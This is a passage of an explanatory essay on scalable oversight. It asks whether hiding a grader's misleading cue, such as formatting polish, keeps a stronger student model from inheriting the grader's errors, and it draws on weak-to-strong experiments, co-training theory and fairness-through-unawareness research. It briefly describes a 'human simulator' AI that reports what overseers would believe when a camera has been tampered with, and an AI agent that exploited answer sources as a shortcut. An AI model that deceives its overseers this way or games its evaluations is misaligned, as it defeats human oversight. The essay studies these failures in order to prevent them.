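# Can a Strong Student Reconstruct the Evidence Withheld from It?

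## How withholding a grader's cue is meant to work, and when it cannot

Many machine-learning models learn from judgements. A person or another model, called the supervisor or grader, gives each answer in a set a score or verdict. The model in training, called the student, adjusts its parameters until it can predict these labels. For example, chatbot developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use its predictions to steer the chatbot.

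Many grading mistakes follow a pattern. A grader may overrate answers that are long, neatly formatted, on a familiar topic or from a reputable source. A cue is a feature like these that the grader relies on and that can mislead the grader. A student that fits the grader's labels closely will learn to reward the cue along with the truth.

One proposed remedy is to keep the grader's labels but remove the cue from what the student sees. The student then cannot tell which labels the cue distorted, so the distortions look like random noise, and there are proofs that errors a student cannot predict average out. Lenders and employers follow the same policy, called fairness through unawareness, when they leave race or sex out of a model's inputs. Both can fail for the same reason. The input may still contain proxies, which are features correlated with the missing one, and a capable student may use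 them to reconstruct what the developer removed.

### The student that predicts its grader

The concern is sharpest where the student is more capable than the grader, because the grader then has to judge work that it cannot fully check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built a small version of that situation at OpenAI, with a weak language model in the place of the human. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels alone. They also trained the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

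PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

A student scores 0 if it is no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues call a student's overtaking its supervisor weak-to-strong generalization.

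Newer methods do better, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents reached 0.97 on the same problem within five days. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's own summary of the work, reports that the agents' best method also reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, it found no significant improvement.

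Imitation is one reason a student may fall short of the ceiling. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that only fits the weak labels should copy its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), an essay with the same name as their paper, compares learning from weak labels to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos, and so learns much as if from a corrected copy. According to the essay, this protection should fail at some point, because a strong enough student with enough data will learn the typos too.

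*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the kind of student to worry about. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and answers questions about what is happening in the vault. People train it to answer using cases they understand. A "direct translator" would report what the system itself has worked out. A "human simulator" would report what a person would believe after watching the camera footage. The two give the same answers in training as long as the people make no mistakes, but different answers when a thief has tampered with the camera. If the people make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake and so fits the labels better. Any systematic error could have this effect.

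One response is to keep the student from knowing enough to simulate anybody. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, a forum post on the same problem, considers this approach and argues against it. The post says the environment will leak some information about how people answer questions. It also expresses unease about "security through obscurity", a safeguard that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. Withholding a cue hides only one feature of each case rather than everything about the grader, which makes the leak easier to define and measure.

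### A grader who likes polish

Some graders overrate polished answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five language models pairs of answers with identical content, one formatted in markdown (notation for headings, bullet points and bold type) and one in plain prose. On a subsample of 30 pairs, four of the five models chose the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human comparison is small, but the four models come from three companies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models also depart from human preferences. The gap was smallest for structured answers, at about 15%, and larger for answers with jargon or vague statements.

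A developer wants to train a student on this grader's scores without passing on the grader's preference for polish. The developer has the grader score the answers in their original form, then trains the student on those same scores but shows it the answers as plain text, without headings, bullet points or bold type.

Plain text can still carry traces of the removed formatting. Writers who format carefully may also open with a summary, write in short parallel sentences and favour certain phrases, and each of these habits is then a proxy for polish. A cue is redundantly encoded when many features carry the same information, so that removing one feature still leaves the information recoverable from the rest.

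Wen and colleagues saw this happen with a different cue, the source of an answer. For a test on computer code, they drew solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would bias the results. One of their AI agents still managed to use the code to group the solutions by the model that had produced them, and found out which groups contained more correct ones. The agent was looking for shortcuts, which an ordinary student in training may not do to the same degree.

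### What a student learns from scores

Suppose that the grader's score L for an answer is

L = Y + b·C + noise

where Y is the answer's true quality, C is its polish, and b is the number of points that the grader adds for each unit of polish. The noise stands for everything else that moves the score, such as haste, and it averages zero for every kind of answer. Write X for what the student sees, which here is the plain text.

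Suppose also that training makes the average squared difference between prediction and score as small as possible. Think of all the answers that look the same to the student. The student has to give them all the same prediction, and the single number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of scores is their mean. So the best prediction is the mean score among answers with the same X, which statisticians write as E[L | X]. Because means add up, this is

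E[L | X] = E[Y | X] + b·E[C | X]

The noise has dropped out of the formula, but polish remains as E[C | X], which replaces the actual polish C. This is the average polish of answers that look like this one without their formatting, and it is the best guess at polish that anyone could make from the plain text. No instruction to estimate polish is needed, because the student's score predictions are more accurate when they include this guess.

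Not every guess does harm. If the plain text holds no hint of the polish, E[C | X] is the same for every answer, all the predictions go up by the same amount, and the ranking of the answers stays as it was. If better answers also tend to be more polished, and the text gives no other hint, the predictions spread out more than the true qualities do, but the order again survives. (The order can reverse if polish goes strongly with bad answers. With b = 0.5, polish would have to fall by more than 2 units for each unit of true quality. The average score is then itself misleading, and withholding cannot repair that.)

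The harm lies in variation of E[C | X] among answers of the same true quality. Two equally good answers then get different predictions, because the text of one suggests that it was the more polished. Leakage is how well the student's input predicts the cue among cases with the same true answer. Where the student can tell the truth from X, leakage can be expressed as a share of variance:

leakage = Var(E[C | X] | Y) / Var(C | Y)

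Leakage is 0 when the text adds nothing to what the truth implies about polish, and 1 when the student can reconstruct the polish exactly. It is certain to be 0 if the text and the polish are independent given the truth. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) traces this old machine-learning condition to Blum and Mitchell's work on examples with two separate "views".

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a more general version of this result. Under squared error, a student that learns the closest function it can represent inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Averaging over answers with the same X is a special case, in which the student inherits b·E[C | X] and filters out b·(C − E[C | X]), the part of the polish that cannot be predicted from the text. Li and Cai also show that the grader's accuracy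 alone does not determine the student's. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 under one set and 6 under the other.

Withholding is an unusual way to get a student to outdo its grader. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the more common explanations: the student has greater capacity than its teacher, or training pushes it harder towards simple solutions, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. Each of these gives the student an advantage over its teacher. Withholding instead takes information away from the student, in the hope that this will make it worse at copying the teacher's errors without making it as much worse at learning the truth.

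**Example: a score for two answers**

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose b = 0.5 and there are two answers, one correct and plain, the other wrong but with 2 more units of polish. The correct answer is truly better by 0.6, and the student can tell this from the text. The remaining unknown is how large a gap in polish the student infers.

| Polish gap that the student sees or infers | Bonus for the wrong answer | Outcome |
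|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (cue visible) | 1.0 | Wrong answer wins by 0.4 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | Wrong answer wins by 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | Tie |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | Correct answer wins by 0.1 |
| 0 (no leakage) | 0 | Correct answer wins by 0.6 |

A student that infers a gap of 1.8 without seeing any bullet points makes almost the same mistake as one that sees the formatting. Withholding the formatting changes the outcome only if it brings the inferred gap below 1.2.

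If polish has only two levels, 2 units apart, and is equally common and leaks equally among right and wrong answers, the gap the student infers is on average twice the leakage, and the tie falls at a leakage of 0.6. The tie falls at a lower leakage when the answers are closer in quality. If the correct answer were better by only 0.1, a leakage above 0.1 would put the wrong answer ahead.

### What a student learns from verdicts

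Many graders pick the better of two answers instead of giving scores, and the student learns to output the more likely choice. Unlike with scores, leakage here has no effect on the student's verdicts until it passes a threshold, after which the effect is large.

**Example: picking the correct answer**

As another illustration, suppose each pair contains one correct and one wrong answer. The grader picks the wrong answer in the 20% of pairs where it is much more polished, and the correct answer in the rest. The student sees both answers as plain text, can tell which one is correct, and outputs the answer the grader is most likely to pick.

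With no proxy in the text, the student can't tell which 20% of the pairs the grader labeled wrong. For any pair it sees, there is an 80% chance that the grader picked the correct answer, so the student gets every pair right by choosing the answer the grader most likely picked.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines two kinds of label noise. Symmetric noise flips every label with the same fixed probability, while instance-dependent noise flips some labels more often than others, depending on the example. Anyone who can see the polish will find that the grader's errors are instance-dependent, and withholding the polish is meant to make them look symmetric.

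Now suppose that a phrase in the text serves as a proxy, indicating with 70% accuracy whether the polish misled the grader. Out of 100 pairs, the phrase occurs in 14 of the 20 where the grader was wrong and in 24 of the 80 where the grader was right. The grader was therefore wrong in 14 of the 38 pairs with the phrase, or 37%. Even in these pairs, the correct answer is still the more likely choice, so the student is still right on every pair.

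With a proxy that is right 90% of the time, the phrase occurs in 18 of the 20 pairs the grader got wrong and in 8 of the 80 it got right. The grader was wrong in 69% of these 26 pairs, so the most likely choice is now the wrong answer, and the student outputs it in all 26. The student copies 18 of the grader's errors and adds 8 in pairs the grader labelled correctly, so it errs on 26% of pairs, against 20% for the grader.

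By the same arithmetic, a student whose proxy has accuracy a starts to output wrong answers when 0.2a is greater than 0.8(1 − a), which happens when a is above 80%. Always guessing that the grader was right, without reading the text, is also 80% accurate, so a proxy changes the student's verdicts only if it beats that guess. Above the threshold, the student's error rate is 0.2a + 0.8(1 − a), which falls as the proxy gets more accurate.

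| Accuracy of the proxy | Pairs in which it occurs | Share of those pairs that the grader got wrong | Student's error rate | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proxy | None | – | 0% | 1 |
| 70% | 38% | 37% | 0% | 1 |
| Just above 80% | 32% | Just over 50% | 32% | −0.6 |
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 26% | −0.3 |
| 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% | 0 |

The error rate is highest just above the threshold. With a perfect proxy, the student copies its grader exactly, as it would if the polish were visible, and makes the same 20 errors. With a proxy just past 80%, the student copies 16 of those errors and adds 16 more, for a total of 32. In this example, removing most of a cue, but not enough of it, produces more errors than removing none.

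*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general theorem that covers the safe side of the threshold. Suppose that, for every input, the chance of a flipped label is below one half and does not depend on which label is true. Then the best yes/no classifier for the corrupted labels is also the best for the clean ones. The condition applies to the inputs the student sees. With the 70% proxy, the chance of a wrong label is 37% in pairs with the phrase and about 10% in the rest, so the condition holds. With the 90% proxy, it fails in the 26 pairs with the phrase.

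The theorem covers only the student's verdicts, which use a cut-off of one half. Menon and colleagues show that for any other cut-off, finding the right classifier requires knowing how often labels flip for each input. Leakage too weak to change any verdict can therefore still distort anything that relies on the student's confidence. With the 70% proxy, the student gives the correct answer a probability of 63% in pairs with the phrase and 90% in pairs without it, although the truth is equally clear to it in both. A developer who acts only on predictions above 75% would discard every pair with the phrase.

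### Assumptions behind the two examples

Both examples assume that the student makes the best prediction its input allows, which would take unlimited data and a student flexible enough to use all of it. Real students are more limited and may not learn some of the grader's errors, even when the input contains traces that would predict them. Burns and colleagues tested the two extremes with simple classifiers built on a model's internal features. When the labels came from supervisors whose judgements the student could reproduce exactly, the student hardly improved on them. When labels of the same accuracy were made by flipping correct ones at random, the student did much better than its labels. In a further test, they wrote the weak supervisor's verdict into every prompt, which amounts to complete leakage. The average PGR was 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks.

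The score formula also assumes that each unit of polish adds the same number of points to every answer. A real grader may rely on polish mainly when the question is hard. The second term then becomes the grader's average error among answers with the same X, and the student gains by predicting that error rather than the polish itself. The student could detect polish in answers to easy questions, where it never swayed the grader, without doing any harm.

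The method also assumes that the student can tell from the plain text which answer is correct. Formatting sometimes carries content, as when headings separate the steps of a proof, so removing it may make the correct answer harder to recognize. If the student perceives less of the correct answer's advantage, a smaller bonus for polish is enough to cancel it. In the score example, if the student perceived only 0.4 of the 0.6 advantage, the tie would fall at an inferred gap of 0.8 instead of 1.2.

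The yes/no example has a single proxy, equally accurate in both directions and unrelated to which answer is correct. Real text is likely to contain many weak proxies, which can add up. Suppose there are two, each right 70% of the time and independent of the other given whether the polish misled the grader. Both occur in about 10 of the 20 pairs that the grader got wrong and in about 7 of the other 80, so where both occur, the grader was wrong 58% of the time. A student that combines both proxies gives the wrong answer in those 17 pairs, while a student that has the same text and labels but can use only one proxy makes no errors.

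## The case for withholding cues from the student

The argument for withholding cues is that it discourages the student from copying the grader's mistakes. A student can reproduce a mistake only by adopting some pattern that covers it. If nothing in the student's input distinguishes the mislabelled cases from the rest, any such pattern also covers many cases that the grader labelled correctly, and the student loses more agreement with the grader than it gains. The student that fits the labels best therefore ignores the errors. Several groups of researchers have proved versions of this claim, starting in 1998.

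### Two views of a web page

The oldest version of this argument comes from work on learning with few labels. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted to train a program to recognise the home pages of university courses from a few labelled pages and many unlabelled ones. Each page had two "views", the words on the page and the words in links to it from other pages. A crude rule that uses one view can supply labels for a learner that uses only the other.

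Blum and Mitchell assume that the two views are conditionally independent given the true label. Among course pages, the words on a page do not help predict the words in links to it, and the same holds among all other pages. Because the rule uses only the words on the page, links to a course page that it missed look just like links to one that it found, and its mistakes are random label flips to the learner reading the links.

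**Example: a rule that misses most course pages**

In Blum and Mitchell's data, 22% of the pages were course home pages. Suppose the rule labels a page "course" when it contains the word "handouts". As a made-up example, suppose 10% of all pages contain the word and 60% of those are course pages. The rule then finds only 27% of the course pages and wrongly labels 5% of the others. Even so, course pages are about five times as likely as other pages to get the label, and within each group, the links don't help predict which pages get it.

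The errors are lopsided, since 73% of true course pages get the label "not a course", while only 5% of other pages get the label "course". Blum and Mitchell correct this by adding more noise. If the learner randomly changes about 40% of the "not a course" labels to "course", both error rates come to 43%. That is below one half, so any method that can learn from evenly flipped labels will work. A learner that does not know the error rates can try every amount of flipping and compare the results on separate data. The correction works whenever the two original error rates add up to less than 1, as they do for any rule that does better than chance.

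For a grader who likes polish, the formatting is one view and the plain text is the other. The match is imperfect because Blum and Mitchell's rule uses only one view, while a grader reads both. A grader who misjudges answers on unfamiliar topics makes errors for reasons the student can see, so hiding the formatting will not turn those errors into noise.

The theorem also leads to a useful check. Take cases with the same true answer, and let α be the share that the grader gets wrong. A student with a true error rate of e disagrees with the grader whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, this gives

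disagreement = e(1 − α) + (1 − e)α = α + e(1 − 2α)

and therefore

e = (disagreement − α) / (1 − 2α)

Under the independence assumption, if the grader's error rate α is 20%, a student that disagrees with the grader on 26% of new cases is wrong on 10% of all new cases, and one that disagrees on 20% is never wrong. A student that matches the labels more closely is therefore more accurate, but no student can disagree with the grader less often than α. If a student's disagreement rate on new cases falls below α, the student must be predicting some of the grader's errors, and the assumption has failed. Anyone with enough correct labels to estimate α can test for this.

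Blum and Mitchell tried co-training on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. They started with 12 labelled pages and two classifiers, one using the words on a page and the other using the words in links to it. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the four pages it was most confident about and added them to a shared training set. The page classifier's error rate fell from 12.9% with the 12 labelled pages alone to 6.2% with co-training. The link classifier's error rate fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain few words. Real pages and links are unlikely to be exactly independent, so the method seems to tolerate some dependence. However, this was a single small dataset, and the classifiers passed on only their most confident labels.

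### Random and predictable errors in one experiment

Burns and colleagues compared predictable and random errors and found that students overcame only the random ones. They recorded the internal features of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family for each item in SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisors and students were all linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of such features.

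Each supervisor could use only some of the features. It learned from 10,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled another 13,000 for the student. The student could use every feature, so it could reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra features no weight.

On test questions, these students disagreed with the supervisor at a rate below its error rate, α, which is the sign that a student is predicting the supervisor's errors.

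In a third test, Burns and colleagues mixed the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones. Real graders probably make both kinds of error. If withholding works, it should turn the errors due to the cue into random ones and leave the rest unchanged.

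The experiment shows what happens when errors are random, but it doesn't show that hiding a cue from the student makes them random. Burns and colleagues call random noise "very disanalogous" to human errors, and students soon learned errors that depended on prompt length, which they could see.

### Why a copied mistake costs agreement elsewhere

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan object to treating a weak supervisor's mistakes as noise. A model or a written rule normally gives the same input the same label every time. They write that there is "no exogenous noise process", and that some inputs just get the wrong label. Common theories of learning from noisy labels do not fit such mistakes.

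Withholding cues from the student is an attempt to create the missing noise. Removing the formatting turns a polished answer and a plain answer with the same words into the same input, which may now have two different labels.

In practice, though, few long answers have an exact twin. The student sees most stripped answers once, with one label, and a flexible student could simply memorise it. The noise averages out only if the student treats similar answers alike. Lang and colleagues turn this condition into a theory with three parts:

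- **Neighbourhoods.** Every case has a set of neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text.
- **Robustness.** A student is robust at a case if it gives that case and all its neighbours the same answer. A looser version of the theory asks only for the same answer on most neighbours.
- **Expansion.** Among cases with the same true answer, some have correct labels and some have wrong ones. The data expand if every sizeable group on one side of this divide has many neighbours on the other side. With an expansion of c, a group that makes up 40% of the correctly labelled cases has neighbours among more than c × 40% of the mislabelled ones.

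If the student copies a wrong label on a case where it is robust, it also gives the wrong answer on all the neighbouring cases, including those with correct labels. It then agrees with the grader on that one case but may disagree on several others. As long as the mislabelled cases are scattered among correctly labelled neighbours, the student therefore fits the labels best overall by answering the mislabelled cases correctly.

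Their bound for student error puts this into numbers. For a student that is robust everywhere,

true error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

The bound is looser still for students that are not robust everywhere. When c is 0, it is no better than the obvious bound, that a student's error rate is at most its rate of disagreement with the grader plus the grader's error rate. When c is 1 and the student's disagreement is α, the bound is half the grader's error rate. A sharper version lowers this to zero and reproduces Blum and Mitchell's formula exactly.

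Lang and colleagues recover that formula by defining two cases as neighbours if they look the same to the student. A student that never sees formatting must give the same answer to texts that differ only in formatting. Withholding a cue therefore makes any student robust to it, whatever the student's size or training method. Withholding does not guarantee expansion, which depends on where the mislabelled cases lie.

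**Example: how a proxy groups the mistakes**

The phrase described earlier, which identifies the grader's errors with 90% accuracy, occurs in 18 of the 20 pairs that the grader mislabelled and in 8 of the other 80. We can treat the pairs as two groups of neighbours, those with the phrase and those without it.

A student that gives the wrong answer wherever the phrase occurs gains 18 agreements with the grader and loses 8. The mislabelled pairs have too few correctly labelled neighbours for the losses to outweigh the gains. Expansion is also low. The 72 correctly labelled pairs without the phrase are 90% of all correctly labelled pairs, but their neighbours include only 2 of the 20 mislabelled pairs, or 10%. Dividing 10% by 90% gives an expansion of 0.11, compared with 1 if there were no proxy.

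With the 70% phrase, copying would gain 14 agreements and lose 24, and expansion is 0.43.

**A test on film reviews**

Lang and colleagues also tried to measure expansion in real data. Their supervisor was a rule that labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. A student that only counts words can match this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, and it then learns nothing beyond the rule. The student in the experiment was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

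The team used paraphrases as neighbours. A paraphrasing model rewrote each review without either word, and GPT-4 then added the correct word back. These paraphrases linked mislabelled reviews to correctly labelled ones.

| True sentiment of the review | Rule's error rate | Measured expansion | Bound on the student's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
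| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was high, and none overall on positive ones. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time but the student disagreed with it at most 29% of the time, so by the earlier check the student was repeating some of the rule's mistakes.

These results support the theory but do not test withholding. The student saw the whole review, including the two words, so any correction came from how the embeddings represent meaning. The measured expansion may also be too high, because the heuristic search for the worst-connected group of reviews could have missed that group.

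### A car's logo and its design

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its example, two models identify the make of a car from a photograph. The student relies on the logo, which is simple, and the supervisor relies on the design of the car, which is complex. The supervisor was trained on a limited number of labels, some of them noisy, so it learned a few false associations between designs and makes. Its mistakes depend on the design and are almost unrelated to the logo, so for the student they act like independent noise and average out over many cars.

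Dong and colleagues model the student and the supervisor as linear regressions on features. The student's features vary in d_s independent directions, and the supervisor's vary in d_w. Their correlation dimension measures the overlap between these two sets of directions. It is 0 if the sets are at right angles, and it equals the size of the smaller set if the larger one contains it. The supervisor labels N examples for the student.

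The result concerns variance, which is the part of a model's error that comes from random noise in the supervisor's own training labels. The supervisor's variance is proportional to d_w. The student's is proportional, with the same constant, to

overlap + (d_s / N) × (d_w − overlap)

The student keeps all of the supervisor's variance inside the overlap, however many labels it gets, but only a fraction d_s/N of the variance outside it. If the student has 100 directions and 10,000 labels, that fraction is 1%. The table applies the formula to a student with 100 directions and a supervisor with 200, the sizes in one of the paper's simulations.

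| Overlap | Share of variance inherited, N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 32.5% | 25.8% | 25.0% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 45.6% | 45.0% |

"Almost independent" thus means that the overlap is small compared with d_w. The overlap cannot be zero if both models can predict the truth exactly, because the truth is then a direction they share. If the supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, the overlap is d_w and the student inherits all of the supervisor's variance. This was the case in the SciQ experiment. Removing a cue from the input reduces the overlap only to the extent that the remaining features are uncorrelated with the cue, because proxies for it also count towards the overlap.

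The team also tested the idea by having models estimate people's ages from 23,708 photographs of faces. They paired one student with five supervisors. The student tended to recover more of the performance gap when the overlap was a smaller share of d_w, and when the team added random noise to the training labels. However, the supervisors also differed in other ways. The student saw the same photographs as they did, so the test concerns differences in features rather than hidden information.

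For withholding, the theorem's main limitation is that it addresses variance, such as when a grader overrates polish because of a few unlucky training examples. Many graders instead have a bias and would overrate polish after any number of examples. Dong and colleagues prove much less about bias. They show that the student's bias is at most the supervisor's plus the error that comes from the limits of the student's own features. In simulations where noise no longer outweighed these other errors, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

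*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) extends the model to a misleading feature available to both student and supervisor. Its example is telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. With enough labels, the student always improves on its supervisor if unusual backgrounds are equally common in their training data. If they are not, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels. A developer who cannot match the two datasets in this respect therefore has a reason to crop out the background, provided that the background cannot be inferred from the animal itself.

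### How much truth the student gives up

The result of Li and Cai on which errors a student inherits does not assume independence. For the same kind of student, they also give an exact formula for the improvement over a single supervisor:

gain = the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent − the truth that the student cannot represent

Both terms are mean squares. Hiding a cue can raise either term but can't lower it, because losing information can't help the student represent anything more accurately. Withholding the formatting helps if it reduces the student's ability to represent the grader's error more than its ability to represent the answer's true quality.

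A developer cannot tell from unlabelled data whether withholding has worked. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds that agree on everything a developer could observe without correct labels. In one, learning from a certain supervisor makes the student worse, with a gain of −1, while in the other the gain is 3. The developer therefore needs some correct labels, even if the student never trains on them.

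### The assumption these results share

The favourable results all require that, among cases with the same true answer, what the student sees gives little clue to where the supervisor went wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on deciding which weak labels to believe, summarises recent theory in similar terms, reporting that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data makes correction possible.

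Burns and colleagues did not have to defend the assumption, since they made the random errors themselves. Blum and Mitchell defend it by pointing out that the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it, but they add that their theorem shows why the assumption is "not really so plausible after all". If the true label were the only thing connecting pages to their links, unlabelled pages and one crude rule would be enough to learn the label, which seems too easy. Real pages and links are likely to have other things in common, such as a subject or a university. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (2025) still relies on the assumption to ensure that when two views agree, they are right and do not just share an error.

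Lang and colleagues replace independence with expansion, a condition that allows the two views to be related and that researchers can estimate from data. This is the most practical of the four defences, although expansion was high enough for only one of the two kinds of review they tested.

Dong and colleagues argue that in a space with very many dimensions, features that carry unrelated information are likely to be almost at right angles. Assuming the information is unrelated is reasonable for a car's logo and design, but less so for an answer's formatting and wording, which usually come from the same writer. Blum and Mitchell's point about separate authors does not help with formatting and wording either. Both arguments suit a cue unrelated to the writer, such as which of two answers the grader read first.

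## The case that a removed attribute stays in the data

Researchers who study discrimination have long argued that deleting race or sex from a person's record does not remove that information, and they have evidence from bail and loan data. The protected attribute in their work corresponds to the cue, and the model that recommends decisions to the student.

### From redlining to redundant encoding

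Discrimination by proxy is older than machine learning. Redlining means denying or limiting financial services in certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. A lender that redlines doesn't need to know an applicant's race, because it can use the address as a proxy.

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination aware data mining*, gave a formal account of redlining. They studied rules that a program extracts from records, such as "refuse credit to applicants from this neighbourhood". They showed that such rules can still discriminate after someone has removed all the discriminatory attributes, if background knowledge links the remaining attributes to the removed ones. Their follow-up, *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010), gave census data as an example of such knowledge.

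**Example: a rule about a neighbourhood**

Suppose a lender refuses 80 of 100 applicants from one neighbourhood, and the census suggests that 90 of the 100 belong to a minority. If so, at most 10 of the refused applicants are from outside the minority. At least 70 of the 80, or seven in eight, must therefore belong to it, although nobody recorded any applicant's race.

An investigator needs the census to discover this pattern, but a model that learns from the lender's past decisions does not. If addresses predict refusals, the model will use addresses, and minority applicants will fare much as they did before.

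In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) extended the argument from single attributes to long records of behaviour. They list discrimination through redundant encoding among the practices that a definition of fairness should rule out, and call it a "successful attack" on "fairness through blindness", their name for fairness through unawareness. Their example is advertising that draws on months or years of online activity. They argue that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, and cite an informal study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

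Dwork and colleagues add that the user, the advertising network and the advertiser may all be unaware of such an encoding. A developer who withholds an attribute can remove only the traces that somebody has noticed.

By 2016, researchers could treat the point as settled. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro dismiss fairness through unawareness in one sentence, as "ineffective due to the existence of redundant encodings", and cite Pedreschi and colleagues. They propose testing a model's output instead of restricting its input. Their standard, equalized odds, requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. For example, the loan approval rate must be the same for every group among people who would repay, and also among people who would default.

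Like equalized odds, leakage compares cases with the same true answer, but it concerns what the student sees rather than what the model predicts. If the input is independent of the attribute given the true answer, any model that uses only this input satisfies equalized odds. If the input reveals the attribute, whether the model satisfies equalized odds depends on what it learns to do with that information.

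### How weak clues add up

US law bars lenders from using race in consumer lending models, so an auditor who wants to compare racial groups often has no record of anyone's race. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual solution, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from surname and location.

The method's name refers to Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. Start with the odds that a random person belongs to a group. For each clue, work out how many times more common it is inside the group than outside it, and multiply:

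odds given both clues = starting odds × ratio for the surname × ratio for the address

This multiplication is correct if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

**Example: a surname and an address**

Suppose 10% of people belong to a group, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. A certain surname is six times as common inside the group as outside it, and so is living in a certain district. Diana and colleagues note that first names are another common clue, so the table also includes a first name that is four times as common inside the group. All the numbers are made up.

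| What the auditor knows | Odds | Probability of belonging to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Surname | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Address | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Surname and address | 36 to 9 | 80% |
| Surname, address and first name | 144 to 9 | 94% |

Given only a person's surname or only their address, the best guess is still that they do not belong to the group, but given both, the best guess is that they do.

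Much weaker clues can do the same if there are enough of them. Suppose two groups are equally large, and each clue points to the right group 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is right 75% of the time with 11 such clues, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101. Someone who checked the clues one by one would see no cause for concern, because each alone is only slightly better than guessing.

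Real clues overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly as clues are added. Members of an extended family may share a surname and live in the same district, so their address adds less to their surname than it would if the two were independent. If 101 clues are all copies of one another, the vote is right only 60% of the time. The number of proxies in a text is therefore a poor guide to leakage unless one also knows how much they overlap.

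An estimate can also be useful without being right about individuals. Diana and colleagues study what a developer needs from a stand-in for race to equalize a model's error rates across groups. One ideal stand-in is the average value of the attribute among people with the same features, provided that the attribute adds no information about the outcome once the features are known. This average is the same quantity as E[C | X], the student's estimate of polish in the score formula. They also show that a stand-in can serve this purpose even where race is hard to predict.

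### A bail algorithm that does not see race

The best-measured case of a blind model treating groups differently comes from New York City. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) trained an algorithm to recommend which defendants to release before trial. It used the current charge and the criminal record, but not race, ethnicity or gender. They set it to release 73% of defendants, the same share the city's judges released. The data covered 595,186 cases between 2008 and 2013.

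Arnold and colleagues wanted to compare white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning whether they would miss a court date or be arrested again if released. This potential is unknown for anyone a judge detained. To estimate it, they relied on a rota that assigns judges to cases almost at random. Some of the 268 judges release many more defendants than others. They plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the judge's release rate, and extended the curve to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. They used the same technique to estimate how often the algorithm would release defendants of each race who had the same potential for misconduct.

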